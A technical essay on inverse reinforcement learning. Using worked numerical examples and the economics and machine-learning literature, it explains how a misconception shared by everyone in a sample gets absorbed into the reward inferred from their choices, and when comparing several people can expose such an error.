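# Misconceptions shared by everyone as a limit on learning values from differences between people

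## Inferring what people value when they believe different things

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what people value from a record of what they do. Economists study almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips on Google Maps. All such methods are difficult because an action depends on both what the person wants and what the person expects to happen, neither of which is in the record.

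A woman goes out for dinner and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. She took a longer route than she needed to, along a street with a noodle shop that happens to be closed. Her path would be the same whether she likes long walks or she wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was closed, and settled for the cafe when she found out.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, put a walk much like this one on a small grid map and had a program weigh the combinations of tastes and beliefs that could lie behind it. If the walker felt sure that the shop was open, the path made most sense when she also liked noodles a lot. If she didn't think it was open, her taste for noodles made no difference at all to how well the program could explain the path. So what an observer can learn about her tastes depends on what the observer supposes about her beliefs.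 (There was a third candidate too: she may have gone the long way to avoid walking past a donut shop that she knew would tempt her.)

### Reward, policy and believed dynamics

The goal is to infer a person's *reward*, a number for how much she values an outcome or an act. Her *policy* gives the probability that she chooses each action in each situation. Her *believed dynamics* are what she expects each action to lead to, which may differ from what it actually leads to.

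Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics as separate unknowns. In their model, a record of behaviour contains choices and their consequences. The choices depend on the reward and the believed dynamics, while the consequences, given the choices, depend only on the real dynamics. An observer who sees the woman try a locked door learns that the shop is closed, but learns nothing directly about what she expected to find.

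To get from reward and beliefs to a policy, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is *soft-optimal choice*: people choose better-seeming actions more often, but not always. Write π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) for the expected value of that action as the person sees it. Then for any two actions a and a′,

log [ π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

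The log-odds of a person choosing one action over another equal the difference between the actions' expected values. If she has only two options and they seem equally good, she picks each half the time. If one seems better by 1, she picks it about 73% of the time, and if by 2, about 88%.

A person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly behaves just like one who cares less and chooses carefully. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) encounters this problem with subjects who chose between two cages, A and B. The size of the reward and the amount of noise enter the choice rule only as a ratio, so no number of choices can separate them. The rule above fixes the noise at one and measures reward in units of noise.

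Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economists' model, a person always takes the option she values most, but her valuation includes passing whims that the observer can't see. In the machine-learning model, she gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scaling the two models produce the same policy, so an observer can't use behaviour to tell them apart.

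The soft-optimal rule is still a simplification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that real human behaviour is much more complex than this rule or its usual competitors, and the simplification can change which preferences are inferred. Evans and colleagues ran their program on someone who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. Under a model with only random noise, the inferred preference was for donuts. When the model also allowed for giving in to temptation, the probability that the person preferred the cafe was 0.59. Everything below assumes the soft-optimal rule and sets aside errors like giving in to temptation, in order to look at errors of belief.

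What remains is to say where Q comes from. It has two parts, the immediate reward and the value of wherever the person thinks she will end up:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ b(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

This is the "soft" form of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for decisions made in sequence. The reward for taking action a in situation s is r(s,a). The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is how much the next step counts relative to this one. The believed dynamics, b(s′|s,a), is the probability she gives to landing in situation s′ if she does a in s, and the first sum runs over all the situations she might land in. V(s′) is how good it is to be in s′, given that she will go on to choose there by the same rule. The second sum runs over the actions open to her, and V is a smoothed version of the value of the best action.

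The real dynamics appear nowhere in this equation. Only b does.

### Why choices alone do not fix both

In the noodle shop example, b is the probability she assigns to the shop being open, N is the extra value to her of noodles over the cafe, and w is how much she likes the detour itself, which is negative if she finds the walk a nuisance. If the shop is closed, she goes on to the cafe. Discounting hardly matters over a ten-minute walk, so the log-odds of her taking the detour are w + bN.

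Now suppose an observer watches her for months and sees her take the detour on 73% of evenings. Assume she doesn't learn from experience, so she gives the shop the same chance each evening. The log-odds of her taking the detour are about 1, which is consistent with many different combinations of beliefs and values.

| Believed chance that the shop is open (b) | Liking for the detour (w) | Extra value of noodles (N) | Log-odds (w + bN) |
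| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | anything | 1 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Watching her for more evenings won't show which row is right, because more data can only make the 73% estimate more precise. But the difference matters if her beliefs change. Suppose someone tells her the shop is closed, so b drops to zero. The woman in the first row still takes the detour 73% of the time, while the other two now have log-odds of −2 and take it about 12% of the time. If one of those two rows is right, an assistant that had settled on the first would keep planning scenic routes for someone who dislikes them.

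Rawat and Rust put the general problem as a count. Let |S| be the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. A policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must sum to one. What lies behind the policy contains, on their count, 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| numbers: the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs. With ten situations and three actions, that makes 20 known numbers and 321 unknown ones. (The survey describes this as having "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

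The count is a bit rough because it leaves out one reward per situation but treats all the believed probabilities as free, although they must sum to one. A strict count for the same example gives 301 unknowns: 30 rewards, 270 beliefs and the discount factor. The conclusion doesn't change. About nine tenths of the unknowns are beliefs, so they are the main source of the difficulty.

Even an observer who knew the person's beliefs and discount factor exactly could not determine the rewards, because there are 30 of them and only 20 numbers to infer them from. The missing ten numbers, one per situation, correspond to what the literature calls *potential shaping*. If we choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, add it to the reward of every action available there, and subtract β times the value of Φ that the person expects in the next situation, then every Q(s,a) rises by Φ(s). The differences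 between actions in each situation therefore don't change, and neither does the policy. Kang gives the proof, along with the converse result that under fixed dynamics no other change to the reward preserves the policy.

The qualifier "under fixed dynamics" matters because the amount to subtract depends on what the person expects to happen next. A change that does not affect choices under one set of beliefs will therefore usually affect the choices of someone with different beliefs.

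When the beliefs are also unknown, many more combinations of rewards and beliefs fit the same behavior. Rawat and Rust mention a trivial way to fit any policy perfectly, which is to set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This in effect explains everything people do by saying that they like doing it. Under that reward, every situation has a value V of exactly zero, so expectations about the next situation drop out of the equation and the fit is perfect whatever the person is assumed to believe.

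### The standard way out

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that what people believe will happen matches what does happen. The observer can then estimate the real dynamics from the recorded consequences and use them in place of b, which removes the 270 unknown beliefs. The discount factor is often taken as known too. Potential shaping remains, and economists commonly deal with it by using information from outside the data to fix the reward of one action in each situation. A well-known model of when to replace bus engines, for instance, uses the cost of a new engine for this. In the example with ten situations and three actions, this leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 known numbers, and the reward is *identified*, which means that unlimited data would determine it uniquely.

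Rawat and Rust call rational expectations "a strong identifying assumption". In the noodle shop example, the shop is closed, so the assumption sets b to zero, and only the reward in the first row of the table fits. If she didn't know the shop was closed, the method predicts her evenings perfectly but gets her tastes wrong. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that most existing algorithms make this assumption and learn incorrect rewards when people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world.

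Herman and colleagues estimate beliefs along with the reward, choosing the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics that together make the record most likely. But their method requires each of these to follow a model with a limited set of parameters, and the answer can only be as good as those restrictions. Reddy and colleagues found that their method could in principle learn beliefs without knowing the rewards, but that in practice this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

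### Pooling people who want the same things

A second person can help. Suppose the woman has a neighbour with the same tastes, the same w and the same N, who is more doubtful about the shop. An investigator has asked both of them. She gives the shop a 75% chance of being open and he gives it 25%. She takes the detour on 73% of evenings, he on 27%, so the log-odds are 1 and −1:

w + 0.75N = 1

w + 0.25N = −1

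Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates w and leaves half of N equal to 2, so N is 4 and w is −2, as in the middle row of the table. Both people dislike the walk but would accept it for a decent chance of noodles.

Subtracting one person's log-odds of making a choice from another's cancels the effect of any taste they share. A shared taste for long walks, for example, would raise both people's log-odds equally, so it can't explain why their log-odds differ. If their tastes are the same, only a difference in belief can explain it. Comparing the size of the difference in choice with the size of the difference in belief gives the value they place on what the belief is about.

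*Pooling* generalizes this by fitting one common reward r to the choices of many people, while allowing each person i a separate set of believed dynamics bᵢ. This removes much of the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because a potential that doesn't show in one person's choices must also not show in the choices of someone with different expectations. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for identifying the reward from experts who act in different environments that the investigator knows. The same algebra applies to people with different beliefs, as long as the investigator knows those beliefs.

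That proviso is needed because pooling does not by itself close the gap between unknown and known numbers. In the example with ten situations and three actions, each new person adds 20 known numbers and, if they might believe anything at all, 270 unknown ones, so the gap is wider with a million people than with one. Pooling helps only when two conditions hold.

One assumption is that people share a reward. Imagine a neighbour who is just as confident about the shop as the woman is, at 75%, and dislikes the walk just as much, but cares only a third as much about noodles. He also takes the detour on 27% of evenings. An investigator who wrongly assumed the two had the same tastes would attribute the whole difference to belief. Their choices must also be equally noisy, since someone who chooses more carelessly has log-odds closer to zero and looks like someone with weaker desires. A shared reward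 is a plausible assumption within a narrow domain, though it is more doubtful for dinner. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) makes this assumption when it learns one reward for a task from people who differ in strategy but not in belief.

The other is some knowledge of how beliefs differ. If the investigator knew only that she was more confident than he was, they could infer from the two log-odds that the gap in belief times N equals 2, but N could be anything from 2 upwards. If they also knew that the gap was one half, they could work out that N is 4. This knowledge might come from asking people, as here, from knowing who had the chance to find out (he walked past the shop at lunchtime and saw the shutters down), or from a model of how people form such beliefs. Whatever the source of this knowledge, pooling relies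 on the difference between people's beliefs, and an error that both people make to the same degree doesn't change that difference.

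## Why an error that everyone makes is read as a value

Suppose a foul-tasting cold remedy cures one cold in five overnight, so its true chance of working is 0.2. Two people with colds disagree about it. One puts the chance at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Both are too hopeful, and on average they are too hopeful by 0.3. (The remedy is imaginary, and so are all the numbers about it below.)

Each person's belief about the remedy has three parts:

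bᵢ = p + m + dᵢ

Here bᵢ is what person i believes the chance to be, and p is the true chance. The *shared error*, m, is the average belief in the sample minus the true chance. The *idiosyncratic error*, dᵢ, is person i's belief minus that average. In the example, m is 0.3 and the values of d are −0.1 and +0.1. The values of d always sum to zero because they are differences from their own average.

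This is only bookkeeping and works for any set of beliefs, so a shared error can arise in several ways. Sometimes everyone holds the mistaken belief, so an analyst would find no one who knows better.

Sometimes most people, but not all, share a misconception. If nine people in ten put the chance at 0.5 and the tenth has read the clinical trial and knows that it is 0.2, the average belief is 0.47 and the shared error is 0.27. The tenth person then has an idiosyncratic "error" d of −0.27, the largest in the group, because d measures distance from the average belief rather than from the true chance.

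Everyone in the sample may hold the mistaken belief even if many people elsewhere do not, perhaps because the whole sample buys from one pharmacist who recommends the product. An analyst who has only that sample is no better able to tell the error from a value than if everyone in the world held the belief.

### How the error gets into the reward

Assume that both people follow the soft-optimal rule. The log-odds of taking the remedy are ub + k, where u is the value of waking up well and k is the negative value of swallowing the remedy. This is the noodle shop formula with new letters. Let u be 10 and k be −4 for both people. The log-odds are 0 for the first person and 2 for the second, so she takes the remedy for half of her colds and he takes it for 88% of his.

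An analyst wants to recover u and k from these frequencies. The analyst has read the trial and knows that p is 0.2. The analyst also knows that her belief is 0.1 below the average and his is 0.1 above it, but not what the average is. Assuming that people are right on average, the analyst gives them beliefs of 0.1 and 0.3:

0.1u + k = 0

0.3u + k = 2

The solution is u = 10 and k = −1. It fits the choices perfectly and gets u right, but the analyst now thinks people barely mind the taste.

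The algebra shows where the error went:

u(p + m + dᵢ) + k = u(p + dᵢ) + (k + um)

The left side is the quantity that drives the choices. The right side is the same quantity as the analyst reads it. The analyst leaves m out of the belief and adds um to the value of swallowing the remedy, which becomes −4 + 10 × 0.3 = −1. In this error, called *absorption*, the analyst fits a false belief as if it were part of the reward.

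As long as people stay wrong in the same way, the analyst's predictions stay accurate, even after some changes. For example, if sweetening the remedy raised k by 1, everyone's log-odds would rise by 1, as the analyst would predict.

The learned reward leads to mistakes when someone acts on the true chance. An assistant that used it to decide for these people would calculate 10 × 0.2 − 1 = +1 and give them the remedy. Their real reward is 10 × 0.2 − 4 = −2, so they would rather not have it. Similarly, if a health agency published the trial and both people believed it, the analyst would expect average use to rise slightly, from 69% to 73%, but it would fall to 12%.

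Economists have found the same pattern with payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes a result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki about firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers can't separately identify a firm's running costs, its entry cost and what it recovers on leaving from its choices, so they usually set one of the three to zero. If the true value isn't zero, the error doesn't affect predictions about adding a known amount to profits, but it biases predictions about changing the probabilities of future conditions and can even reverse their sign. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) also warns that setting one option's payoff to zero is "not innocuous" for this second kind of prediction.

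### The argument in four steps

The remedy example is an instance of a general argument:

1. A person's choices show only how her beliefs and her rewards combine.
2. Pooling separates the two only through differences between people.
3. A shared error makes no difference between people.
4. The choices therefore leave the average belief open, and the analyst has to set it by convention, usually by assuming that people are right on average.

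If all four steps are true, any error in the average belief ends up in the reward. There are good objections to each step, though, and some steps need more careful wording as a result.

### Choices show only how beliefs and rewards combine

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this step with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, each gets their share, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness.

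Manski imagines six types of proposer. Each aims either to get as much as possible or to maximize the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a way of caring about both equally. Each also has one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer.

| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair-minded |
| --- | --- | --- |
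| It rises from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| It rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of everything | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Four of the six types offer half. If every proposer in a laboratory had the belief in the middle row, the selfish proposers would behave exactly like the fair-minded ones, and an observer could not tell them apart, however many games they played.

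Decision theorists can object that some choices do reveal beliefs. An analyst could offer the woman with the cold a choice between a dollar if the remedy works and a dollar with a known 50% chance. If she prefers the known chance, she presumably thinks the remedy will probably fail. Varying the known chance would narrow down her belief further, and the taste of the remedy wouldn't affect her choices. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) similarly shows, in theory, that an analyst with rich enough data on how people choose at random can identify incorrect beliefs.

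This kind of inference works only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on what happens. In the bet on the remedy, a dollar has to be worth as much to the woman when she is ill as when she is well. If money is worth more to her when she is well enough to go out and spend it, she will be more inclined to bet on the remedy and will seem more hopeful than she is. The analyst therefore has to assume something about her values to learn her beliefs.

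*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) offers a way around this, in which the person also makes a choice about a second, related event for each way the first might turn out. But somebody has to set up such choices on purpose. A record of who took the remedy and when doesn't contain them, so the step holds for records like that.

### Pooling works through differences

Some theorems seem to imply that pooling can do much better than this. For two experts with the same reward, Rolland and colleagues subtract the logarithms of one expert's choice probabilities from the other's. The reward cancels, leaving equations whose only unknowns are the values V that each expert attaches to each situation. With ten situations and three actions, there are 30 equations for 20 unknowns. If 19 of the equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a constant added to every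 reward, which affects nobody's choices.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on results like this one, in which two sufficiently different environments are enough. Its learner chooses where to watch the expert so that it needs as few demonstrations as possible.

As with the noodle shop, two people with different beliefs can take the place of two environments only if the analyst knows what each of them believes. For the two people with colds, those beliefs are 0.4 and 0.6, which already include the shared error. An analyst who supplies 0.1 and 0.3 instead gets an equally definite answer, but finds that k is −1 when it should be −4. In problems with many steps, the analyst can sometimes detect this mistake because the supplied beliefs don't fit the choices, but that isn't possible with a single decision like this one.

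Without the levels, the analyst has only the gaps of 2 in log-odds and 0.2 in belief, which give u and nothing else.

### A shared error makes no difference between people

Adding 0.3 to both beliefs leaves the gap between them at 0.2. But a shared mistake need not add the same amount to everyone's belief. For instance, people may all double every probability.

Suppose the remedy comes in a mild form, which works with chance 0.1, and a strong form, which works with chance 0.3 and tastes just as bad. One person has the mild form and the other has the strong form. Both believe the chance is twice what it really is, so they believe 0.2 and 0.6. Their shared mistake makes the gap between their beliefs 0.4 when the real gap is 0.2, so the step is false as stated.

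The analyst is no better off for it. With u at 10 and k at −4 as before, the log-odds are −2 and 2. An analyst who assumes that both people know the real chances writes:

0.1u + k = −2

0.3u + k = 2

Now the analyst infers that u is 20 and k is −4. This is right about the taste, but it means the analyst thinks people value waking up well twice as much as they do. For the strong form, the learned reward is 20 × 0.3 − 4 = +2, which favours taking it, while the real reward is 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1.

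Both versions of the example are cases of one formula. If everyone turns a true chance p into a belief a + cp, and the analyst assumes that they believe p, then the analyst finds

û = cu and k̂ = k + au

where the hats mark the analyst's estimates. In the first version a is 0.3 and c is 1, so the whole error goes into the dislike of the taste. In the second a is 0 and c is 2, so it goes into the value of being well.

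If c is zero in the formula, people's beliefs do not respond to the real chances at all, and the analyst concludes that they don't care whether they get well. Manski reports a similar result from a model of schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what an education will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about the returns to schooling.

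The step should therefore say that a different reward could also produce any difference between people that a shared error of this kind produces. This applies only to errors that follow a straight line. If people exaggerated small chances and played down large ones, their log-odds would follow a curve as the true chance varied. An analyst with data at three or more chances might notice the curve, provided that the soft-optimal rule was right.

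### The average belief is a convention

The classic argument against this step comes from *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961), which proposed rational expectations. Muth allows any particular firm to be wrong, and firms to disagree a great deal about future prices, as long as their expectations scatter around the correct prediction. In the notation used here, m is zero and the values of d can be anything.

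His reason is that if firms were wrong on average, someone who knew better could make money by storing goods to sell later, running a firm or selling forecasts. Such opportunities disappear only when the average expectation is correct. He also points to studies in which an industry's average expectation was as accurate as an elaborate system of equations, although individual opinions varied considerably.

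This argument is decent for commodity prices but doesn't apply well to cold remedies. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* objects that competition drives out producers with bad expectations only if the benefits of good expectations outweigh the costs. Correcting a stranger's opinion of a cold remedy earns little money, and the people who sell the remedy profit from the mistake.

People also have trouble correcting themselves. Manski points out that they face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had chosen differently. Someone who takes the remedy and wakes up well doesn't know whether she would have woken up well anyway. Economists disagree about the returns to schooling, so Manski sees no reason to think teenagers have the right answer.

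He suggests two reasons why economists assume rational expectations anyway. The assumption closes a model neatly, and with only choice data, a researcher who rejected it would have to make some other unsupported assumption. Philosophers use a similar rule when they ask how one could interpret a speaker whose beliefs, desires and language are all unknown. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter starts by assuming, rather than discovering, that the speaker's statements are true and rational wherever a coherent reading allows.

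An analyst who is uncomfortable with the convention might prefer to make no assumption about the average belief and let the data determine it. In the first version of the remedy example, this produces a whole line of answers. Whatever shared error the analyst supposes, u is 10 and k is −1 − 10m:

| Supposed shared error (m) | Beliefs assigned to the two people | k | Log-odds | Value of taking the remedy at the true chance |
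| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 and 2 | +2 |
| 0 (right on average) | 0.1 and 0.3 | −1 | 0 and 2 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.4 | −2 | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 (the truth) | 0.4 and 0.6 | −4 | 0 and 2 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 and 1 | −8 | 0 and 2 | −6 |

The table stops at −0.1 and 0.7 because a probability can't be less than 0 or more than 1. The reward is therefore partially identified. The analyst knows u exactly and knows that k lies between −8 and 0, but can't tell whether these people should take the remedy.

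The convention of assuming that people are right on average occasionally implies an impossible probability, which shows the analyst that the assumption is wrong. In the group where one person in ten had read the trial, for example, it would give that person a belief of 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07.

A Bayesian analyst can instead assign probabilities to all the answers that fit, but the result then depends on the probabilities the analyst started with. Clifton works this out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) for the other player in the ultimatum game, the one who accepts or refuses.

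The responder in Clifton's model refuses low offers because of a dislike of unfairness, F, and the gain, I, that the responder expects in later rounds from a reputation for refusing. The responder accepts an offer below 0.4 of the pot only if the offer exceeds F + I. Clifton compares two explanations, one with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 and the other with the numbers swapped. The sum is 0.2 in both, so both fit any record of past games equally well, and the proposer remains exactly as confident in each as before seeing any data.

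Then the two play one more round, which both know is the last, so only F matters. Suppose the first explanation is true, and the responder will accept anything above 0.15. A proposer who began 90% sure of the second explanation expects about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from offering just over 0.05, and about 0.85 from offering just over 0.15. The proposer makes the smaller offer, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. A proposer who began at 50% would have made the larger offer, and the responder would have accepted it.

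The analyst of the cold remedy lacks an anchor, which is a fact about beliefs or rewards that doesn't come from the choices. Measuring what just one of the two people believes would be enough to determine m, as would learning from another source how much they dislike the taste.

People seem to use facts like these all the time. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites studies in which people had little trouble working out each other's mistakes and allowing for them. Most people who saw a neighbour swallow something disgusting every night would guess that he expected it to do him a lot of good, because they already know that nobody likes the taste.

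### Why more people do not help

With two people, the analyst had two equations and three unknowns: u, k and m. A third person adds another equation and, if the analyst knows how far that person's belief is from the average, no new unknown. The three equations still can't separate k from m, because the two appear in every equation only in the combination k + um. Adding more people would determine that sum, but not how much of it is k and how much is um.

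Large samples average out idiosyncratic error. Suppose beliefs about the remedy have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across the whole population. The average belief in a random sample will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 0.01 for 100 people. But the distance from 0.5 to the truth remains 0.3 however large the sample is.

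The next table shows the estimates of k made by an analyst who knows that u is 10 and assumes that the people in the sample are right on average. The estimates centre on −1, but the true value is −4.

| People in the sample | Chance variation in the average belief | Shared error in the population | Chance variation in the estimate of k | Distance from the estimate to the truth, in units of that variation |
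| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 300 |

When everyone makes the same error, data from more people makes the estimate of their values more precise but no closer to the truth. An analyst who accurately reported the chance variation would report a lot of uncertainty with one person and almost none with 10,000.

Muth argued that differences between firms' expectations have a negligible effect on the aggregate as long as one firm's error is not strongly correlated with the errors of others. A shared error is the extreme case of correlation, in which everyone errs in the same direction. He left open whether biases in expectations mattered in practice.

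When only the people in the sample share an error, it matters a great deal whom the analyst adds. Suppose each pharmacist in a city passes on a mistaken view of the remedy to all his customers, and these mistakes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 across the city. Sampling a hundred customers of one pharmacist leaves an error of about 0.3 in the average belief, while sampling one customer from each of a hundred pharmacists reduces it to about 0.03. But if all the pharmacists learned about the remedy from the same misleading brochure, their mistakes do not average out, however many of them the analyst visits.

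When most people but not all hold the error, a larger sample contains more people who know the truth. In the group where one person in ten had read the trial, increasing the sample from ten people to a thousand raises the number who had read it from one to a hundred. But the average belief stays at 0.47, and the analyst cannot tell from the choices that those hundred are the ones who are right.

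## When a shared error shows up as a poor fit

The shared error about the cold remedy was absorbed into the reward because it concerned an outcome, waking up well, that both people valued equally. Many mistakes instead concern a step towards an outcome. If people disagree about what comes after that step, their choices can reveal the shared error.

Suppose the same two people can also spend an evening queueing at a walk-in clinic for an injection. The clinic can see only one in five of those who queue, but both people think the chance of being seen is one half. She is certain that the injection works, while he thinks it has a 40% chance of working. Everyone who is seen gets the injection, so the only decision is whether to queue.

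Waking up well is worth 10 to both of them, as before, so being seen is worth 10 to her and 4 to him. Let queueing be worth −4 to both. Her log-odds of queueing are −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, and his are −4 + 0.5 × 4 = −2. She queues on 73% of evenings when she has a cold, and he queues on 12%.

The analyst knows what each of them thinks of the injection and has correctly learned from their choices about the remedy that waking up well is worth 10. The analyst also knows that the clinic sees one person in five, and assumes they know this too.

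| | Her | Him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of being seen | 10 | 4 |
| Actual log-odds of queueing | 1 | −2 |
| Log-odds if they knew the true chance | −2 | −3.2 |
| Bonus for queueing that would make up the difference | 3 | 1.2 |

To explain her choices, the analyst has to suppose that queueing is worth 3 more than it really is, but only 1.2 more to explain his. A bonus of 3 for both would fit her but be 1.8 too big for him, and the analyst would predict that he queues on 45% of evenings when he actually queues on 12%. With a hundred evenings from each person, a discrepancy of 1.8 is nearly five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

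The analyst can also work out the error without asking anyone. The two people's log-odds differ by 3 and their values of being seen differ by 6, so if they share a belief about the queue, it must be 3/6, or one half.

This depends on knowing that waking up well is worth 10. An analyst with only the clinic record could set that value at 25, and both people's choices would then fit the true chance of 0.2 perfectly. The shared error would end up in the analyst's estimate of the value of being well, as it did with the two strengths of the remedy.

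### The condition for absorption

The same reasoning works for any number of steps. Let D(s′|s,a) be the amount by which everyone overestimates the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. D is negative for outcomes that people underestimate and sums to zero over s′, because everyone's probabilities still sum to one. Person i believes the dynamics bᵢ = qᵢ + D, where qᵢ is what the analyst supposes person i believes. The analyst gets the differences between people right and leaves out only D.

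Putting qᵢ + D into the soft Bellman equation and moving one term gives

Qᵢ(s,a) = [ r(s,a) + β Σ D(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′) ] + β Σ qᵢ(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′)

This is also the equation for someone who believes qᵢ and whose reward is the expression in square brackets. As Rawat and Rust explain, the equation has only one solution for a given reward and set of beliefs, so this imaginary person has the same values and the same policy as the real one. The analyst can therefore reproduce person i's choices exactly with the reward

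r(s,a) + β Σ D(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′)

The added term is the bonus from the table. In the clinic example, D is +0.3 for being seen and −0.3 for not being seen, so the bonus is 0.3 times the difference in value between the two outcomes (discounting hardly matters over one evening).

D is the same for everyone, but Vᵢ is person i's valuation of later situations, which depends on everything that person believes about what comes after. If the added term is the same for everyone, a single reward fits them all and fully absorbs the shared error. This happens when D concerns final outcomes that everyone values alike, as with the remedy. It would also happen at the clinic if the two people agreed about the injection.

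Absorption can be complete even if the added terms differ, because potential shaping leaves some freedom in each person's reward. One common reward fits everyone if the analyst can find a potential Φᵢ for each person such that

β Σ D(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′) + Φᵢ(s) − β Σ qᵢ(s′|s,a) Φᵢ(s′)

is the same for all of them. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same idea for one reward in two known environments: if shaping can make two different-looking rewards identical, the observer can't identify the reward. At the clinic, this freedom lets the analyst add a value for the injection itself, such as dislike of needles. But that changes both people's log-odds by the same amount, so it can't account for the 1.8.

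A shared error is also hard to see when people's valuations differ only slightly. If being seen were worth 10 to her and 9.5 to him, the bonuses would be 3 and 2.85. The analyst would need about 1,700 evenings from each of them for the 0.15 difference to reach two standard errors.

### Why it takes two people

One person's choices can never produce a misfit of this kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any values V at all, exactly one reward produces both:

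r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ b(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The analyst can put any beliefs b, true or false, into this formula and get a reward that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the resulting reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

With two people, the formula has to give the same reward for both. Cao and colleagues show that if the two differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors, the common reward "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". Most interest in this theorem has been in the second possibility. For shared errors, the possibility that no common reward exists matters more, because it means the two people's choices can contradict the analyst's assumptions.

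"Enough" has an exact meaning here. Write T and T̃ for the two people's dynamics and β and β̃ for their discount factors. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − β Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − β̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every situation and action only when w or w̃ is the same in every situation. In other words, no potential except a constant can change both people's rewards in the same way.

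This is awkward to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turn it into a condition on a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics. The matrix has a row for each combination of situation and action. Its rank, the number of independent rows, must be 2|S| − 1, which is one less than the number of unknown values because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choices.

With ten situations and four actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns. Solving for the unknowns uses at most 19 of the equations. That leaves at least 21 as conditions that the two people's choices must satisfy if they share a reward and hold the beliefs the analyst supplied. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 randomly generated problems with 18 situations and five actions. Each had 90 equations with rank 35, which left 55 conditions.

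The leftover equations provide a test only if someone looks at them. Rolland and colleagues assume in their proof that a common reward exists. Their procedure checks the rank and then solves the equations by least squares, which returns the best compromise whether or not any reward fits exactly. At the clinic, least squares would give queueing a value of −1.9 and predict that she queues on 52% of evenings and he on 25%. The analyst would have to compare these figures with the real 73% and 12% to notice the problem.

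They also give a margin for errors in the dynamics. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the rank condition is safe from these errors if the matrix's second-smallest singular value, a measure of how close it is to losing rank, is more than about 2.5 times the largest error in the supplied dynamics. But this guarantees only that at most one reward can fit, up to a constant. If the supplied beliefs are wrong, a reward that fits can be wrong too.

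### Things nobody controls

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the situation is a variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its present value and not on what anyone does. This is true even if the weather behaves differently for each expert. Adding any fixed amount to the reward for everything people do on sunny days would not change their choices, because nobody can bring about more sunny days.

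This ignorance is harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the variable. In a simulated grid with 400 situations and a changing wind, four experts revealed as much as any larger number would have. The recovered reward was wrong, but it still led to the right behaviour under a new pattern of wind. The ignorance would matter if an assistant could offer people a move to a sunnier country.

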